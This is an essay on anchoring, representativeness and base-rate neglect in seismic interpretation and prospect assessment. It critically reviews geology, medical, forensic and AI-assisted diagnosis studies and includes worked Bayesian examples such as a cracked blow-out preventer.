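The anchors in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments were numbers, but geologists have extended the idea to models and beliefs. Bond and colleagues defined anchoring bias as a failure to adjust from "experts' beliefs, dominant approaches, or initial ideas". In their example, an interpreter who knows that a section comes from the Gulf of Mexico considers only salt structures, because they are the accepted explanation there. *Fault interpretation in seismic reflection data* (Alcalde, Bond and colleagues, 2019) gives a North Sea example, in which the interpreter expects a stretched crust, looks for normal faults and misses the signs that the rock was later squeezed.

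Interpreters want this kind of information. Some participants asked where Bond's artificial section came from, and some wrote guesses such as "Gulf of Mexico?" on their drawings. Bond describes a poster at a 2006 Geological Society of London meeting on which the researchers asked people to interpret the same section and then stick a dot on a world map to show where they thought it came from. The dots were spread across the globe, though they clustered a little, perhaps because people could see where others had put theirs.

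Analogues can also act as anchors. Macrae (2013), in *Uncertainty in geoscience interpretation*, cites Delfiner's warning that the known field chosen for comparison may anchor the whole evaluation of a prospect, and Delfiner's advice that geologists should state the circumstances in which the comparison holds. Bond adds that fashions within the profession can have the same effect, as with the enthusiasm for curved faults and inversion that dominated thinking about the UK North Sea in the 1980s and 1990s.

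The way interpreters work makes early decisions hard to undo. Once an interpreter has decided which features are faults, she has largely decided which features can be layers, and matching the layers across each fault then determines how she thinks the rock moved. On paper she can go back and forth between faults and layers, but Bond points out that interpretation software doesn't make this easy. Other people later build a reservoir model on her interpretation, and Macrae notes that starting again can then take weeks or months. A team that keeps a doubtful interpretation at that stage may know it is doubtful but have decided that redoing it would take too long, which is a serious problem but not a mental shortcut.

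### Six interpreters and new well data

*That's Why It's Called Interpretation* (Rankey and Mitchell, 2003) reports the experiment that geologists cite most often for conceptual anchoring. Rankey and Mitchell gave six geoscientists seismic and well data from a carbonate reef system, a body of limestone built largely by marine organisms. Part way through, they supplied more well data and asked the interpreters to reassess their work. According to Alcalde and colleagues, the new data changed the predicted porosity (the share of the rock that is pore space) and net-to-gross (the share that is good enough to count as reservoir). These changes did not fit the initial interpretations, yet most of the interpreters felt that theirs needed no substantial revision.

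This is the right kind of experiment because it records what people do when evidence arrives after they have committed to an interpretation. But it lacks a standard for how much they should have changed their minds. For example, an interpreter can accept that the porosity is lower than she predicted and still correctly believe that she drew the reef in the right place.

Keeping an interpretation can be right even when new evidence counts against it. Suppose that 80% of the structures in a region formed by extension and 20% by inversion. The odds on extension are 4 to 1, so an interpreter draws extension. A new well then finds something three times as likely under inversion as under extension. The odds fall to 4 to 3, and the probability of extension falls from 80% to 57%. Extension is still more likely, so she should keep her drawing but be much less sure of it. If a second, independent well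 finds equally strong evidence for inversion, the odds become 4 to 9 and she should draw inversion. An experimenter who looks only at the drawings would see no change after the first well and might call it anchoring. He would need her probabilities from before and after the well to tell whether she reacted properly.

Another of Rankey and Mitchell's findings makes anchoring more plausible. The interpreters called the task "relatively straightforward", but their horizons differed significantly in some areas. They could not all have been right in those areas, so some of them were keeping a wrong interpretation, though the new data may not have given them enough reason to notice.

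Bond cites the experiment as evidence that early anchoring to a single model is the norm, but six people are weak evidence for such a general claim. Even if all six had refused to change anything, the share of geoscientists who would do the same could plausibly be as low as about 60%.

Macrae also describes a study by Torvela and Bond (2011), in which 24 people interpreted a deepwater belt of folds and thrusts. Most of the drawings agreed with the standard theoretical models of such belts, but those that agreed less were closer to the real structure. This is better evidence that accepted models can mislead, because it compares the interpretations with the real structure. It doesn't show how the models misled the participants, who may have kept a standard model after seeing signs against it, or may never have thought of another, which would be availability.

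### A faulted section from the Browse Basin

Alcalde and colleagues' 2019 experiment was much larger, with 161 students at universities in the UK, France and Spain. The researchers gave them part of a seismic section, about 15 kilometres long, from the Browse Basin off north-west Australia. They randomly assigned each student an image stretched vertically to either two or four times its natural height. The students had 15 to 30 minutes to draw the main faults as deep as they could and to add a layer boundary showing how far the faults had moved it. The researchers concluded that the stretching, which they had expected to matter, had little effect on the interpretations, and that the students' early choice of a geological model had a large effect.

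The image contains fairly continuous bands that slope down to the right, broken up by a messier pattern that slopes down to the left. A student therefore had to decide which of the two was the faulting. Published interpretations of the area favour the messy pattern and show normal faults sloping down to the left. The students' drawings fell almost entirely into three types:

| Faults drawn | Layers drawn | Students |
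|---|---|---|
| Down to the left, normal | Down to the right | 35 |
| Down to the right, reverse | Down to the right | 31 |
| Down to the right, normal | Down to the left | 24 |
| Down to the left, reverse | Down to the left, not matched across the fault | 1 |

Of the students who drew left-sloping faults, 97% made them normal. Of those who drew right-sloping faults, 56% made them reverse and 44% made them normal. These percentages come from the 91 students who showed both a clear slope and a direction of movement, 36 with left-sloping faults and 55 with right-sloping ones. The main result therefore leaves out 69 of the paper's 160 interpretations, or 43%. A larger group of 119 showed a clear slope, 67 down to the right and 52 down to the left. The text gives the number of unclear drawings excluded at this stage as 15, but a figure caption gives 41, and only 41 fits the totals.

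The comparison between the two stretched images has worse problems. The paper reports that 28 students drew right-sloping faults on the less stretched image, but its percentages for fault movement imply 32. It also gives conflicting figures for how steeply students drew the reverse faults. In the text, the median is 22° on the more stretched image and 16° on the less stretched one, after correcting for the stretching. In the table, the medians are 21° and 23°. Stretching therefore appears to have affected the reverse faults if the text is correct, but hardly at all if the table is. The conclusion that stretching had little influence may be right, but these numbers are weak evidence for it.

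#### Were the students anchored?

The 97% is the weakest evidence that students kept their first interpretation, though it looks like the strongest. Alcalde and colleagues explain that once a student takes the right-sloping bands to be layers and the left-sloping pattern to be faults, the angle between them always produces normal faults. A student who studied the whole image with an open mind before settling on left-sloping faults would therefore have drawn the same thing as one who picked a fault in the first ten seconds and never reconsidered it.

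Better evidence comes from the 24 students who drew right-sloping normal faults. They had used up the clearest bands as faults, so they had to find layers elsewhere, and they often drew them straight across visible reflections. They may have been protecting an early decision from the data, but one of the paper's reviewers objected that they might not have known that layers should follow reflections. Alcalde, Bond and colleagues answered in *Responses to Reviewer #1* (2019) that all the students had some experience of seismic interpretation. They also pointed out that hardly anybody drew left-sloping reverse faults, which would have cut across the reflections even more obviously. This suggests that the students did respond to the data, at least when the conflict was obvious.

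Both reviewers doubted that the experiment demonstrated anchoring. One asked how anyone could tell that a model was anchored when the students had so little time and received no further data that might have changed their minds. The researchers conceded that they had inferred anchoring from the finished drawings. They compared a student's first choice of fault to the starting value in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments. But the most important feature of those experiments was that the experimenters supplied the starting value. The students chose their own, presumably because it looked right to them, and nobody recorded when they chose it.

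Using students also limits the result. Alcalde and colleagues chose participants with similar experience so that differences in expertise would not obscure the effect of the stretched image. Among the students with a complete model, 22 of 68 undergraduates and 9 of 21 postgraduates drew right-sloping reverse faults, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Comparing undergraduates with postgraduates provides very little evidence about professionals who have interpreted hundreds of sections.

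The researchers also argue that textbook knowledge had no visible effect on the slopes of the faults. Textbooks usually show normal faults at 45° to 60°, while the students' normal faults sloped at 14° to 30° after a rough conversion from time to depth. But the students saw stretched images, not the converted section. After correction, the median left-sloping fault was 21° on the more stretched image and 29° on the less stretched one. On the page, these faults sloped at about 57° and 48°, both within the textbook range. The right-sloping normal faults were much flatter on the page, at about 25° to 35°, so textbook angles may well have guided some students but can't have guided all of them.

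In a related online experiment, Alcalde, Bond and Randle (2017, *Framing bias*) asked 761 people how confident they were in interpretations presented in different styles. Only four of 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference. Removing the seismic image from behind the interpretation was the only change that lowered confidence in both examples tested.

### Anchoring, confirmation bias and prior knowledge

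Researchers often use "anchoring" and "confirmation bias" for the same behaviour. In 2007, Bond and colleagues suggested that interpreters who ask for a section's location may become anchored to the structures they expect there. In her 2015 review, Bond described the same requests as a sign of confirmation bias. Either explanation could be true, but the two biases are different, and both differ from making good use of prior knowledge.

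Conceptual anchoring makes an interpreter's final answer depend too much on her starting point, whereas confirmation bias affects which evidence she looks for and how she treats it. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin described confirmation bias in 1890, in a passage quoted by Macrae, when he wrote that "the mind lingers with pleasure upon the facts that fall happily into" a favoured theory. An interpreter can read the evidence fairly and still be anchored because she moves too little in response to it. She can also favour a theory that she reached late, after rejecting her first.

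Findings are often hard to attribute to a particular bias. Chadwick showed in the 1970s that geologists remembered arch-shaped folds more readily than trough-shaped ones, and recalled some features of folds as textbooks draw them rather than as they had appeared in the field. Bond describes this as seeing what one expects to see, and Macrae suggests confirmation bias, but it could equally be an effect of memory that doesn't involve defending a theory.

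Prior knowledge is different because it deserves weight. If most structures in a basin are extensional, a geologist who starts with extension is using the base rate, and withholding the location would make her interpretations less accurate. Bond, in *Recognize conceptual uncertainty and bias*, says that such knowledge helps interpreters fill holes in the data and narrow down the possible concepts. But the geologist makes a mistake if she counts the same knowledge twice. She chooses extension because of the location, reads an ambiguous reflection as a normal fault because she has chosen extension, and then cites the fault as independent support for extension. Bond warns that extra data may increase confidence in a favourite model when it should be narrowing the options, and double counting is one way this can happen.

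An experiment could separate these explanations by randomly assigning each participant a starting point that carries no information about the geology. Each participant could toss a coin to decide whether to sketch a thrust or an extensional structure as a warm-up, then interpret the section freely. If those who began with a thrust favoured thrusts more than those who began with an extensional structure, the starting point would have influenced them. A third group with no warm-up would show what people draw when left alone. Telling half the participants that the section came from the North Sea and half that it came from the Gulf of Mexico would not work, because a sensible interpreter should take the location into account.

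The warm-up would also make one explanation easier to recall, so the researchers would need another step to distinguish anchoring from availability. They could show every participant the same written alternatives before the free interpretation. AAPG Explorer's *Interpretation skills hone with experience* describes an exercise in which Bond's group offered participants five possible interpretations of a section and let them choose one or draw their own. A similar exercise would work here, with the five interpretations in shuffled order.

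After the free interpretation, the participants would give a probability for each tectonic setting, then revise their probabilities as they received well data in stages. Half would receive the evidence for extension first and half the evidence against it. If the pieces of evidence are independent, Bayes' rule gives the same final probabilities in either order, so a difference between the groups would mean that early evidence had too much influence. To look for confirmation bias, the researchers could let some participants choose which well to see next. An interpreter who favours extension might ask only for wells likely to support it, which would be a poor choice of evidence even if she then weighed it fairly. Participants who receive every well in a fixed order can't select their evidence, so any remaining effect would have to come from how they weigh it.

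If the starting sketch raised the share of participants who finally drew thrusts from 40% to 60%, such an experiment would need about 100 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Recruiting that many is feasible, since Macrae (2016) surveyed 444 experienced geoscientists for *Increasing the quality of seismic interpretation*.

Recording interpreters as they work would also help. *Workflow and Problem Solving in Seismic Interpretation*, a conference abstract, describes a study in which researchers filmed geologists and geophysicists from several angles as they spent an hour interpreting two intersecting seismic lines, then interviewed them immediately afterwards. Such a film would show which fault a student drew first, how long she hesitated and whether she erased anything. Alcalde and colleagues had to guess these details.

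### A label in the triage notes

A much larger study, from medicine, concerns a first idea supplied by someone else. In emergency departments, a nurse usually records the reason for the visit before the physician sees the patient. Ly, Shekelle and Song (2023), in *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making*, examined 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs hospitals by patients who had heart failure and were short of breath. Heart failure causes breathlessness, but so can the lung clots in Ly's study of recent cases. The recorded reason mentioned heart failure in only about 4% of the visits, although all the patients had it.

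Physicians tested 13.2% of all the patients for a lung clot. After adjusting for differences between patients, Ly and colleagues found that a mention of heart failure reduced testing by 4.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 5.7), or about a third. When physicians did test patients with this mention for clots, they took 15 minutes longer to do so. They also ordered a blood test for heart failure more often for these patients. About 1.1% of all patients were found to have a clot within 30 days, with no significant difference between those with and without the mention.

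UCLA Health, in *“Anchoring bias” can delay testing and diagnosis by physicians*, took the equal 30-day rates as a sign that anchoring may have delayed diagnoses. If patients with the label were just as likely to have a clot, the label was no reason to test them less. The true rates may differ, since the confidence interval allows for about a fifth fewer clots among the labelled patients. But even that difference would not justify a third fewer tests, if tests should be proportional to risk.

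The label wasn't assigned at random, however. JournalFeed, in *Anchoring: does triage information bias our workup?*, points out that the groups' medical histories differed, with 43.6% of the labelled patients previously admitted for worsening heart failure, compared with 25.5% of the others. Ly and colleagues adjusted for what the records contained, but a nurse may write "heart failure" because the patient has swollen legs and says it feels like last time. Physicians can see and hear that too, so they may be responding to the patient rather than the label. Some of the tests also have uses other than finding lung clots, so a fall in testing doesn't necessarily mean that physicians stopped suspecting clots.

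The study was large, but its direct evidence of missed clots is limited. Labelled patients were 0.15 percentage points less likely to be diagnosed with a clot in the emergency department. With only about 4,400 labelled patients, that difference is roughly seven people.

AHRQ PSNet's *Evidence for anchoring bias during physician decision-making* (2023) describes anchoring as focusing on an initial diagnosis despite later evidence to the contrary. Ly and colleagues showed fairly convincingly that an early label is associated with a narrower search, but they didn't observe what evidence came later or what the physicians made of it. For a geologist, the equivalent would be a file name such as "thrust prospect 4" on a section she hasn't opened yet.

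### Fingerprints and context

Forensic examiners are useful subjects because researchers can show them the same evidence twice and change only the context. Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006), in *Contextual information renders experts vulnerable to making erroneous identifications*, did this with five experienced fingerprint examiners. Each unknowingly received a pair of prints that he or she had judged to be a match about five years earlier. A colleague said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched when it linked an American lawyer to the 2004 Madrid train bombings, but asked the examiner to ignore this and look only at the prints. Three of the five now said that the prints did not match, a fourth couldn't decide, and one repeated the original judgement.

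The result is striking, but the story was extremely suggestive, and there was no comparison group to show how often examiners change their minds without one. *Why Experts Make Errors* (Dror and Charlton, 2006) added that comparison, using six examiners and milder context, such as a claim that the suspect had confessed. The examiners reversed four of 24 earlier judgements when the context pointed the other way, and two of 24 when there was no context. If context made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would occur about one time in three. The second study therefore confirms that examiners are inconsistent but provides little evidence of how much ordinary context sways them.

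Fingerprint examination is an imperfect comparison for geological interpretation. A confession is relevant to whether a suspect is guilty, but the court will hear about it separately, so an examiner who lets it influence the fingerprint report causes the court to count it twice. A geologist normally has to combine the regional geology with the image herself. Permanently hiding the location from her would throw away information, which can be avoided by revealing it after she has written down what the image alone suggests.

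### When a machine reads the image first

Radiologists increasingly see a computer's opinion alongside the image, so researchers can easily use that opinion to assign the first idea. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct grade 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. Part of each gap arose because correct suggestions helped, but experience clearly gave some protection against wrong ones. Bond's comparison of students and veterans did not find such protection.

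A randomised trial has since found a similar effect with written cases. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) gave 44 physicians in Pakistan access to a language model's advice on six cases. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained planted errors. That group scored 73% on average, against 85% for the others, even though all the physicians had been trained to use AI. Because the bad advice was assigned at random, differences between patients or physicians are unlikely to explain the gap. The trial can't separate anchoring from ordinary trust in a source that is usually right.

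Varying the order of the opinions comes closer to testing anchoring. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 clinicians to see an AI system's diagnosis either before or after giving their own. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first and 82% when it went second, a difference that could be due to chance. Clinicians with only conventional resources scored 75%. Clinicians could still have anchored on the AI's diagnosis without losing much accuracy, because the AI alone scored about 90%. A trial that varied the order and also planted errors in the advice would show what happens when the first opinion is wrong.

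## Judging likelihood by resemblance: the representativeness heuristic

Once an interpreter has settled on an explanation, her company will want to know how likely it is to be right. Tversky and Kahneman argued that people often judge likelihood by resemblance. Kahneman later used the term "attribute substitution" for answering an easier question in place of a hard one.

Tversky and Kahneman's first example was Steve, a shy and tidy man with a passion for detail. People rank Steve's possible occupations by probability in exactly the same order as they rank them by similarity, so they judge him more likely to be a librarian than a farmer. The description fits librarians better, but there are far more farmers. Suppose there are 20 male farmers for every male librarian, and the description fits 40% of the librarians and 5% of the farmers. Among 100 librarians and 2,000 farmers, it would fit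 40 librarians and 100 farmers, so the chance that Steve is a librarian is only about 29%.

Resemblance doesn't depend on the base rate, the size of a sample or the reliability of a description, although all three should affect a probability.

### Engineers and lawyers

To test whether people neglect base rates, Tversky and Kahneman showed participants short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 professionals. They told some participants that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others the reverse. Participants estimated the probability that each sketch described an engineer.

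If a sketch's likelihood ratio is L, the odds that it describes an engineer should be L × 70/30 in the first condition and L × 30/70 in the second. The odds should therefore be (0.7/0.3)², or 5.44, times as high in the first condition whatever L is, so the experimenters didn't need to know how informative a sketch was. If a sketch fits engineers three times as well as lawyers, for example, the correct probabilities are 88% and 56%. But participants in the two conditions gave essentially the same probabilities.

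Participants did understand the base rate. Without a sketch, they correctly put the chance that someone was an engineer at 70% in one condition and 30% in the other. One sketch described Dick, a married man of 30 who was able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. These details are irrelevant to whether he was an engineer, yet participants put the chance at 50% in both conditions. Apparently they noticed that Dick looked no more like an engineer than a lawyer, and treated that as even odds.

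### Small samples

Tversky and Kahneman asked 95 undergraduates about two hospitals, one with about 45 births a day and the other with about 15. Over a year, each hospital recorded the days on which more than 60% of the babies were boys. Most of the students (53) thought the hospitals would record about the same number of such days, and the rest split evenly between the larger hospital and the smaller one. The correct answer is the smaller hospital. At least ten of its 15 babies would have to be boys, which should happen by chance on about 55 days a year. At the larger hospital, at least 28 of 45 would have to be boys, which should happen on about 25 days.

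Another of their problems concerns an urn of red and white balls, two thirds of them one colour and one third the other. One person draws five balls and gets four red and one white. Another draws 20 and gets 12 red and eight white. The second person has stronger evidence that the urn is mostly red, but most people think the first person's evidence is much stronger, because 80% is more impressive than 60%. Each red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red and each white ball halves them, so only the difference between the two counts matters. The first person has three more reds than whites, which gives odds of 2³, or 8 to 1. The second has four more, which gives 2⁴, or 16 to 1.

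The same problem can be posed with wells instead of balls. If the success rate of wells in a new area is either two-thirds or one-third, four discoveries in five independent wells are weaker evidence for the higher rate than 12 discoveries in 20.

The urn problem also shows a limit of the heuristic. Resemblance explains which sample people find more convincing, but not why their odds for both are far less extreme than the correct ones. This pattern, called conservatism, is usual in such problems. It means that people give the drawn balls too little weight, whereas they give a personality sketch too much.

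People also expect short sequences to look random. Begg tells his trainees that he has tossed a fair coin seven times and asks them to bet on HHHHTTT, THHTHTT or TTTTTTT. THHTHTT looks the most typical, but each sequence has a probability of 1 in 128. People can easily think it more likely because mixed results as a group are much more likely than seven tails. Of the 128 possible sequences, 35 contain exactly three heads and only one contains none. An explorer who has drilled four dry wells and feels that a discovery is due makes a related mistake. Her next well may even be less likely to succeed than she first thought, because four failures are evidence about the area.

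Experienced research psychologists make similar errors with their own kind of data. Tversky and Kahneman told them about a significant result from 20 participants and asked how likely a repeat with another ten was to be significant too. The median answer was 85%. The correct figure was a little under 50%, even if the true effect was as large as the first result suggested. Tversky and Kahneman called the belief that a small sample will resemble its source the "law of small numbers", and argued that it leads researchers to run studies that are too small and then read too much into them. Of the evidence on trained people, this comes closest to showing that professionals hold that belief.

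### Weak evidence and extreme predictions

Predicting by resemblance also makes forecasts too extreme. Tversky and Kahneman gave people written accounts of one practice lesson by each of several student teachers. Some people rated the quality of each lesson as a percentile, and others predicted each teacher's percentile standing five years later. The two sets of answers were identical. A single lesson is a poor guide to a career, so the predictions should have been much closer to the average.

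When two quantities have a roughly straight-line relationship, the best forecast is

predicted value = average + correlation × (standard deviations by which the evidence exceeds its average) × standard deviation of the quantity

Suppose that sandstones in a basin have an average porosity of 20%, with a standard deviation of four percentage points, and that a seismic measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with porosity. If the measurement at a prospect is two standard deviations above its average, the best forecast is 20 + 0.5 × 2 × 4, or 24%. A geologist who assumes that porosity is as many standard deviations above average as the measurement would predict 28%.

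This pull towards the average is called regression to the mean, and people who don't expect it tend to invent causes for it. Flight instructors told Tversky and Kahneman that trainees usually did worse after praise for a very smooth landing and better after harsh criticism of a rough one. The instructors concluded that criticism works and praise does harm. But an unusually good or bad landing is usually partly luck, so the next is likely to be more ordinary whatever the instructor does. A company that drills a second well beside an unusually productive one should also expect the second to produce less, and shouldn't assume from this that the rock gets worse in that direction.

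Consistent evidence makes people especially confident. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's examples, people feel surer about predicting a student's final grades from a first year of straight Bs than from a mixture of As and Cs. Yet evidence is often consistent because it is redundant. Three measurements calculated from the same seismic survey may all indicate gas because they share a flaw. Three independent sources of the same quality would agree less often but predict better.

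### Stories with more detail

Under the conjunction rule, two things together can't be more probable than either alone. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, argued that people break this rule because a combination can be more representative than one of its parts. Their best-known example is Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Begg reports that nearly 90% of respondents think she is more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

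In geology, the extra detail is often a mechanism. "The fault seals because clay smeared along it as the rock moved" describes only one of several ways a fault can seal, yet it sounds more convincing than "the fault seals". Considering the mechanism may give a geologist good reason to think a seal is more likely than she had thought. She must then raise her probability that the fault seals by any means, which can't be lower than her probability that it seals by clay smear.

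Tversky and Kahneman also found that a more detailed forecast got a higher probability when separate groups judged each version. One group judged the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations, and another judged the chance of an invasion together with a suspension. This design addresses the objection that people may read "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist", which would make their answer reasonable. As *Conjunction Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out, the first group can't have taken the question to mean a suspension without an invasion, because they never saw the other version.

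Physicians make this error too. Collins's *Debating the conjunction fallacy* reproduces a question from Tversky and Kahneman's study of 103 internists. The physicians read about a woman with a blood clot in the lung and ranked a list of conditions by how likely she was to experience them. The list included weakness on one side of the body, which is not typical of such a clot, and the same weakness combined with breathlessness, which is typical. Many physicians ranked the combination above the weakness alone. The instructions said that the patient could have more than one of the conditions, which makes a misreading less likely.

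Arkes, Aberegg and Arpin (2022) found a similar error but a different explanation in a larger and more recent study, *Analysis of Physicians’ Probability Estimates of a Medical Outcome*. They asked 84 lung specialists for the chance that a biopsy of a spot on a patient's lung would reveal cancer, then for the chance that the spot was cancerous and the chance that a biopsy would detect the cancer if it was. The first answer should equal the product of the other two, but on average it was 20 percentage points higher. For 73 of the specialists, the overall figure was at least as high as one of its two components. Obstetricians did little better on a two-step question about a difficult birth, even when they gave the component probabilities first. Across all 215 physicians, 78% made the error, and only one gave an overall figure exactly equal to the product.

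Arkes and colleagues doubt that representativeness was the cause, because neither question included an untypical component that a typical one could make more convincing. They think the physicians either didn't know the multiplication rule or didn't realise it applied. The study is good evidence that physicians overrate two-step outcomes, but such errors may not all come from resemblance. Anyone who estimates the probability of a chain of geological conditions could make the same mistake without comparing the prospect to anything.

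### Physicians and test results

In 1978, Casscells and colleagues asked 60 students and physicians at Harvard how likely a person who tests positive for a disease is to have it. In their question, which appears in NEJM's *“Numbers Traps” in Clinical Practice*, the disease affects one person in 1,000 and the test has a false positive rate of 5%. Eleven of the 60 correctly answered about 2%. When researchers repeated the question in 2014, 14 of 61 people got it right, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The question is slightly unfair because it doesn't say how often the test detects the disease, and the 2% answer assumes that it nearly always does.

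*Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) filled that gap by stating that the test detects every case. The median answer from 553 primary care practitioners in the United States was still 95%, and it was the same for residents and fully trained physicians. The typical practitioner must have used the share of healthy people whom the test correctly clears, which was 95%. Physicians often confuse the chance of disease after a positive result with the test's sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, but sensitivity was 100% in this question.

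Morgan and colleagues also described four ordinary patients and asked for the probability of disease before and after a test. The table compares the median answers with the ranges that an expert panel drew from published research.

| Condition | Before the test | Evidence | After a positive test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 80% | 25–42% | 95% | 46–65% |
| Breast cancer | 5% | 0.2–0.3% | 50% | 3–9% |
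| Poor blood supply to the heart | 10% | 1–4.4% | 70% | 2–11% |
| Urinary tract infection | 20% | 0–1% | 80% | 0–8.3% |

The practitioners overestimated every probability, but not always because they neglected the base rate. For breast cancer, their main error was starting from a base rate about 20 times too high. Their answers implied that a positive mammogram multiplies the odds of cancer by about 44, compared with 13 to 33 in the research. If they had started from 0.3%, the same multiplier would have given about 12%, not 50%. For the heart patient, they also greatly overrated the test. An exercise stress test multiplies the odds by less than three, so even their own starting point of 10% should have led to at most 23%.

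These errors affect treatment. After a negative chest X-ray, the median practitioner still put the chance of pneumonia at 50%, although the research suggested 10% to 19%, and 73% of practitioners would have prescribed antibiotics.

Whether clinical experience helps is uncertain. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave eight problems about test results to 30 physicians and 56 students. They scored each answer from −4 for a very confident mistake to +4 for a very confident correct answer. Physicians averaged −0.55 and students −0.83, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among the physicians, the 19 specialists and senior doctors averaged −0.15 and the 11 residents −1.24. That gap is large, but the groups are small, and even the senior group's mistakes, weighted by confidence,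 slightly outweighed its correct answers.

### A cracked blow-out preventer

Begg uses a similar problem with oil and mining professionals. A blow-out preventer is a stack of heavy valves on top of a well that can seal it if fluid surges up under pressure. Suppose that one preventer in 1,000 has serious cracks. An X-ray detects 99% of cracked preventers and gives a false alarm for 2% of sound ones. An inspector X-rays a preventer chosen at random, and the result is positive. Here is what should happen if the company X-rays 100,000 of them:

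| | Positive X-ray | Negative X-ray | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cracked | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Sound | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,097 | 97,903 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,097 preventers with a positive X-ray, 99 are cracked, so a preventer that tests positive has a 4.7% chance of being cracked. The X-ray is very good, but there are so many sound preventers that false alarms greatly outnumber real cracks.

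The odds form gives the same answer. The likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.02, or 49.5, and multiplying it by odds of 1 to 999 gives about 1 to 20. The X-ray is strong evidence, because it raises the probability from 0.1% to 4.7%. A company might well decide that a 4.7% chance of a crack in its last line of defence justifies taking the preventer out of service. A second positive X-ray would raise the probability to 71% if its errors were independent of the first one's, but they may not be, because a harmless scratch that caused one false alarm would probably cause another.

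The base rate of one in 1,000 applies because the inspector chose the preventer at random. If he had X-rayed it because it was leaking, the right base rate would be the proportion of leaking preventers that are cracked. If that were one in ten, the same positive result would mean an 85% chance of a crack.

Begg presents the professionals' answers as an example of base-rate neglect. He asked for an intuitive assessment during training, so the exercise tests first impressions rather than considered work. It also can't show that judging by resemblance caused the neglect. Someone who answers 99% may think a positive result is typical of a cracked preventer, or may have confused the two conditional probabilities.

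### Frequencies, wording and replications

Lejarraga and Hertwig point out that a 1967 review of more than 160 experiments found that probability theory described people's inferences fairly well. Tversky and Kahneman rejected that conclusion in 1974. Many of the earlier experiments let people draw samples and learn from experience, whereas the later ones mostly used short written problems.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has been the most persistent critic of the written problems. He argues that many of the errors come from asking for the probability of a single event, and that they shrink or disappear when the same information is given as counts. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* credits him and Ulrich Hoffrage with showing in 1995 that "natural frequencies" make such problems easier. These are counts that keep the base rate visible, as in the table of preventers, which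 shows the 1,998 false alarms that a reader would otherwise have to calculate from "one in 1,000" and "2%".

Natural frequencies help people with Bayesian inference, but most still get the answer wrong. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* reports a success rate of about 10% among clinicians given conditional probabilities. A meta-analysis cited in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks* found that 76% of participants, who included professionals and laypeople, failed even with natural frequencies.

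Tversky and Kahneman themselves reported in 1983 that stating problems as frequencies reduces the conjunction error, so the dispute is partly about emphasis. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, agrees with Gigerenzer that many of the proposed heuristics need closer examination, but has less sympathy for his attempt to dismiss the findings. Collins seems right. If a change of format improves the answers, confusing presentation must cause some of the errors, but professionals still have to work with the formats they are given. A geologist estimating the chance that one prospect holds oil has no ready-made count, and most of the work of producing one is deciding which other structures to include.

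Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig also objected that "probable" doesn't always mean mathematical probability. In everyday speech it can mean plausible or well supported, and the feminist bank teller is arguably a more plausible character. They thought "and" was ambiguous too, since "bank tellers and feminists" can mean everyone in either group. Cheng, Fong and colleagues tested different wordings in a preregistered replication with 1,032 people. The Linda error appeared again, and they found no support for ambiguity as its cause. But James, a second character from the earlier research, produced no conjunction error, so the effect depends on more than adding a fitting detail.

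Tversky and Kahneman's older problems on sample size and random sequences have replicated well. When researchers repeated nine of the problems from the 1972 paper with 623 people recruited online, eight gave the original result.

Base-rate neglect varies more than the engineer and lawyer experiment suggests. Gigerenzer and two colleagues found in 1988 that participants gave the base rate more weight when they drew the descriptions from an urn themselves. People who only read that a description was chosen at random may not fully believe it. Such doubt would be justified for a real prospect, because nobody picks drilling locations at random.

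### Choosing an analogue that looks right

A geologist assessing a prospect often looks for a known field that resembles it. If she finds one with the same dome shape, sandstone of the same age and a bright reflection at the crest, the prospect seems likely to succeed. But well-known fields are all successes. Dry structures that look the same may outnumber them, but few papers describe the dry ones.

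Suppose companies have drilled 100 structures in a basin, and 15 contained oil. Twelve of those 15 have the dome, the sandstone and the reflection, but so do 34 of the 85 dry ones. The prospect looks like 80% of the oil fields, and that figure stays in the geologist's mind. But only 12 of the 46 structures that look like this held oil, so her prospect's chance is 26%. The resemblance has raised the chance from 15%, which is a useful increase but much smaller than the comparison with a famous field suggests.

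An analogue becomes more persuasive the more features it shares with the prospect, but, as with High Spot, a shared feature is evidence of oil only if it is less common in dry structures than in oil-bearing ones. The interpreter should therefore compare the prospect with every drilled structure that shares its main features, including the dry ones. The analogue's volumes and recovery figures can also mislead her by anchoring her estimates.

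Applying a base rate also takes judgement. The success rate of past wells is a good guide to prospects that companies have left undrilled only because two countries dispute the territory, but a poor one to the last undrilled structure in a heavily explored block, which earlier companies probably passed over because it looked unpromising.

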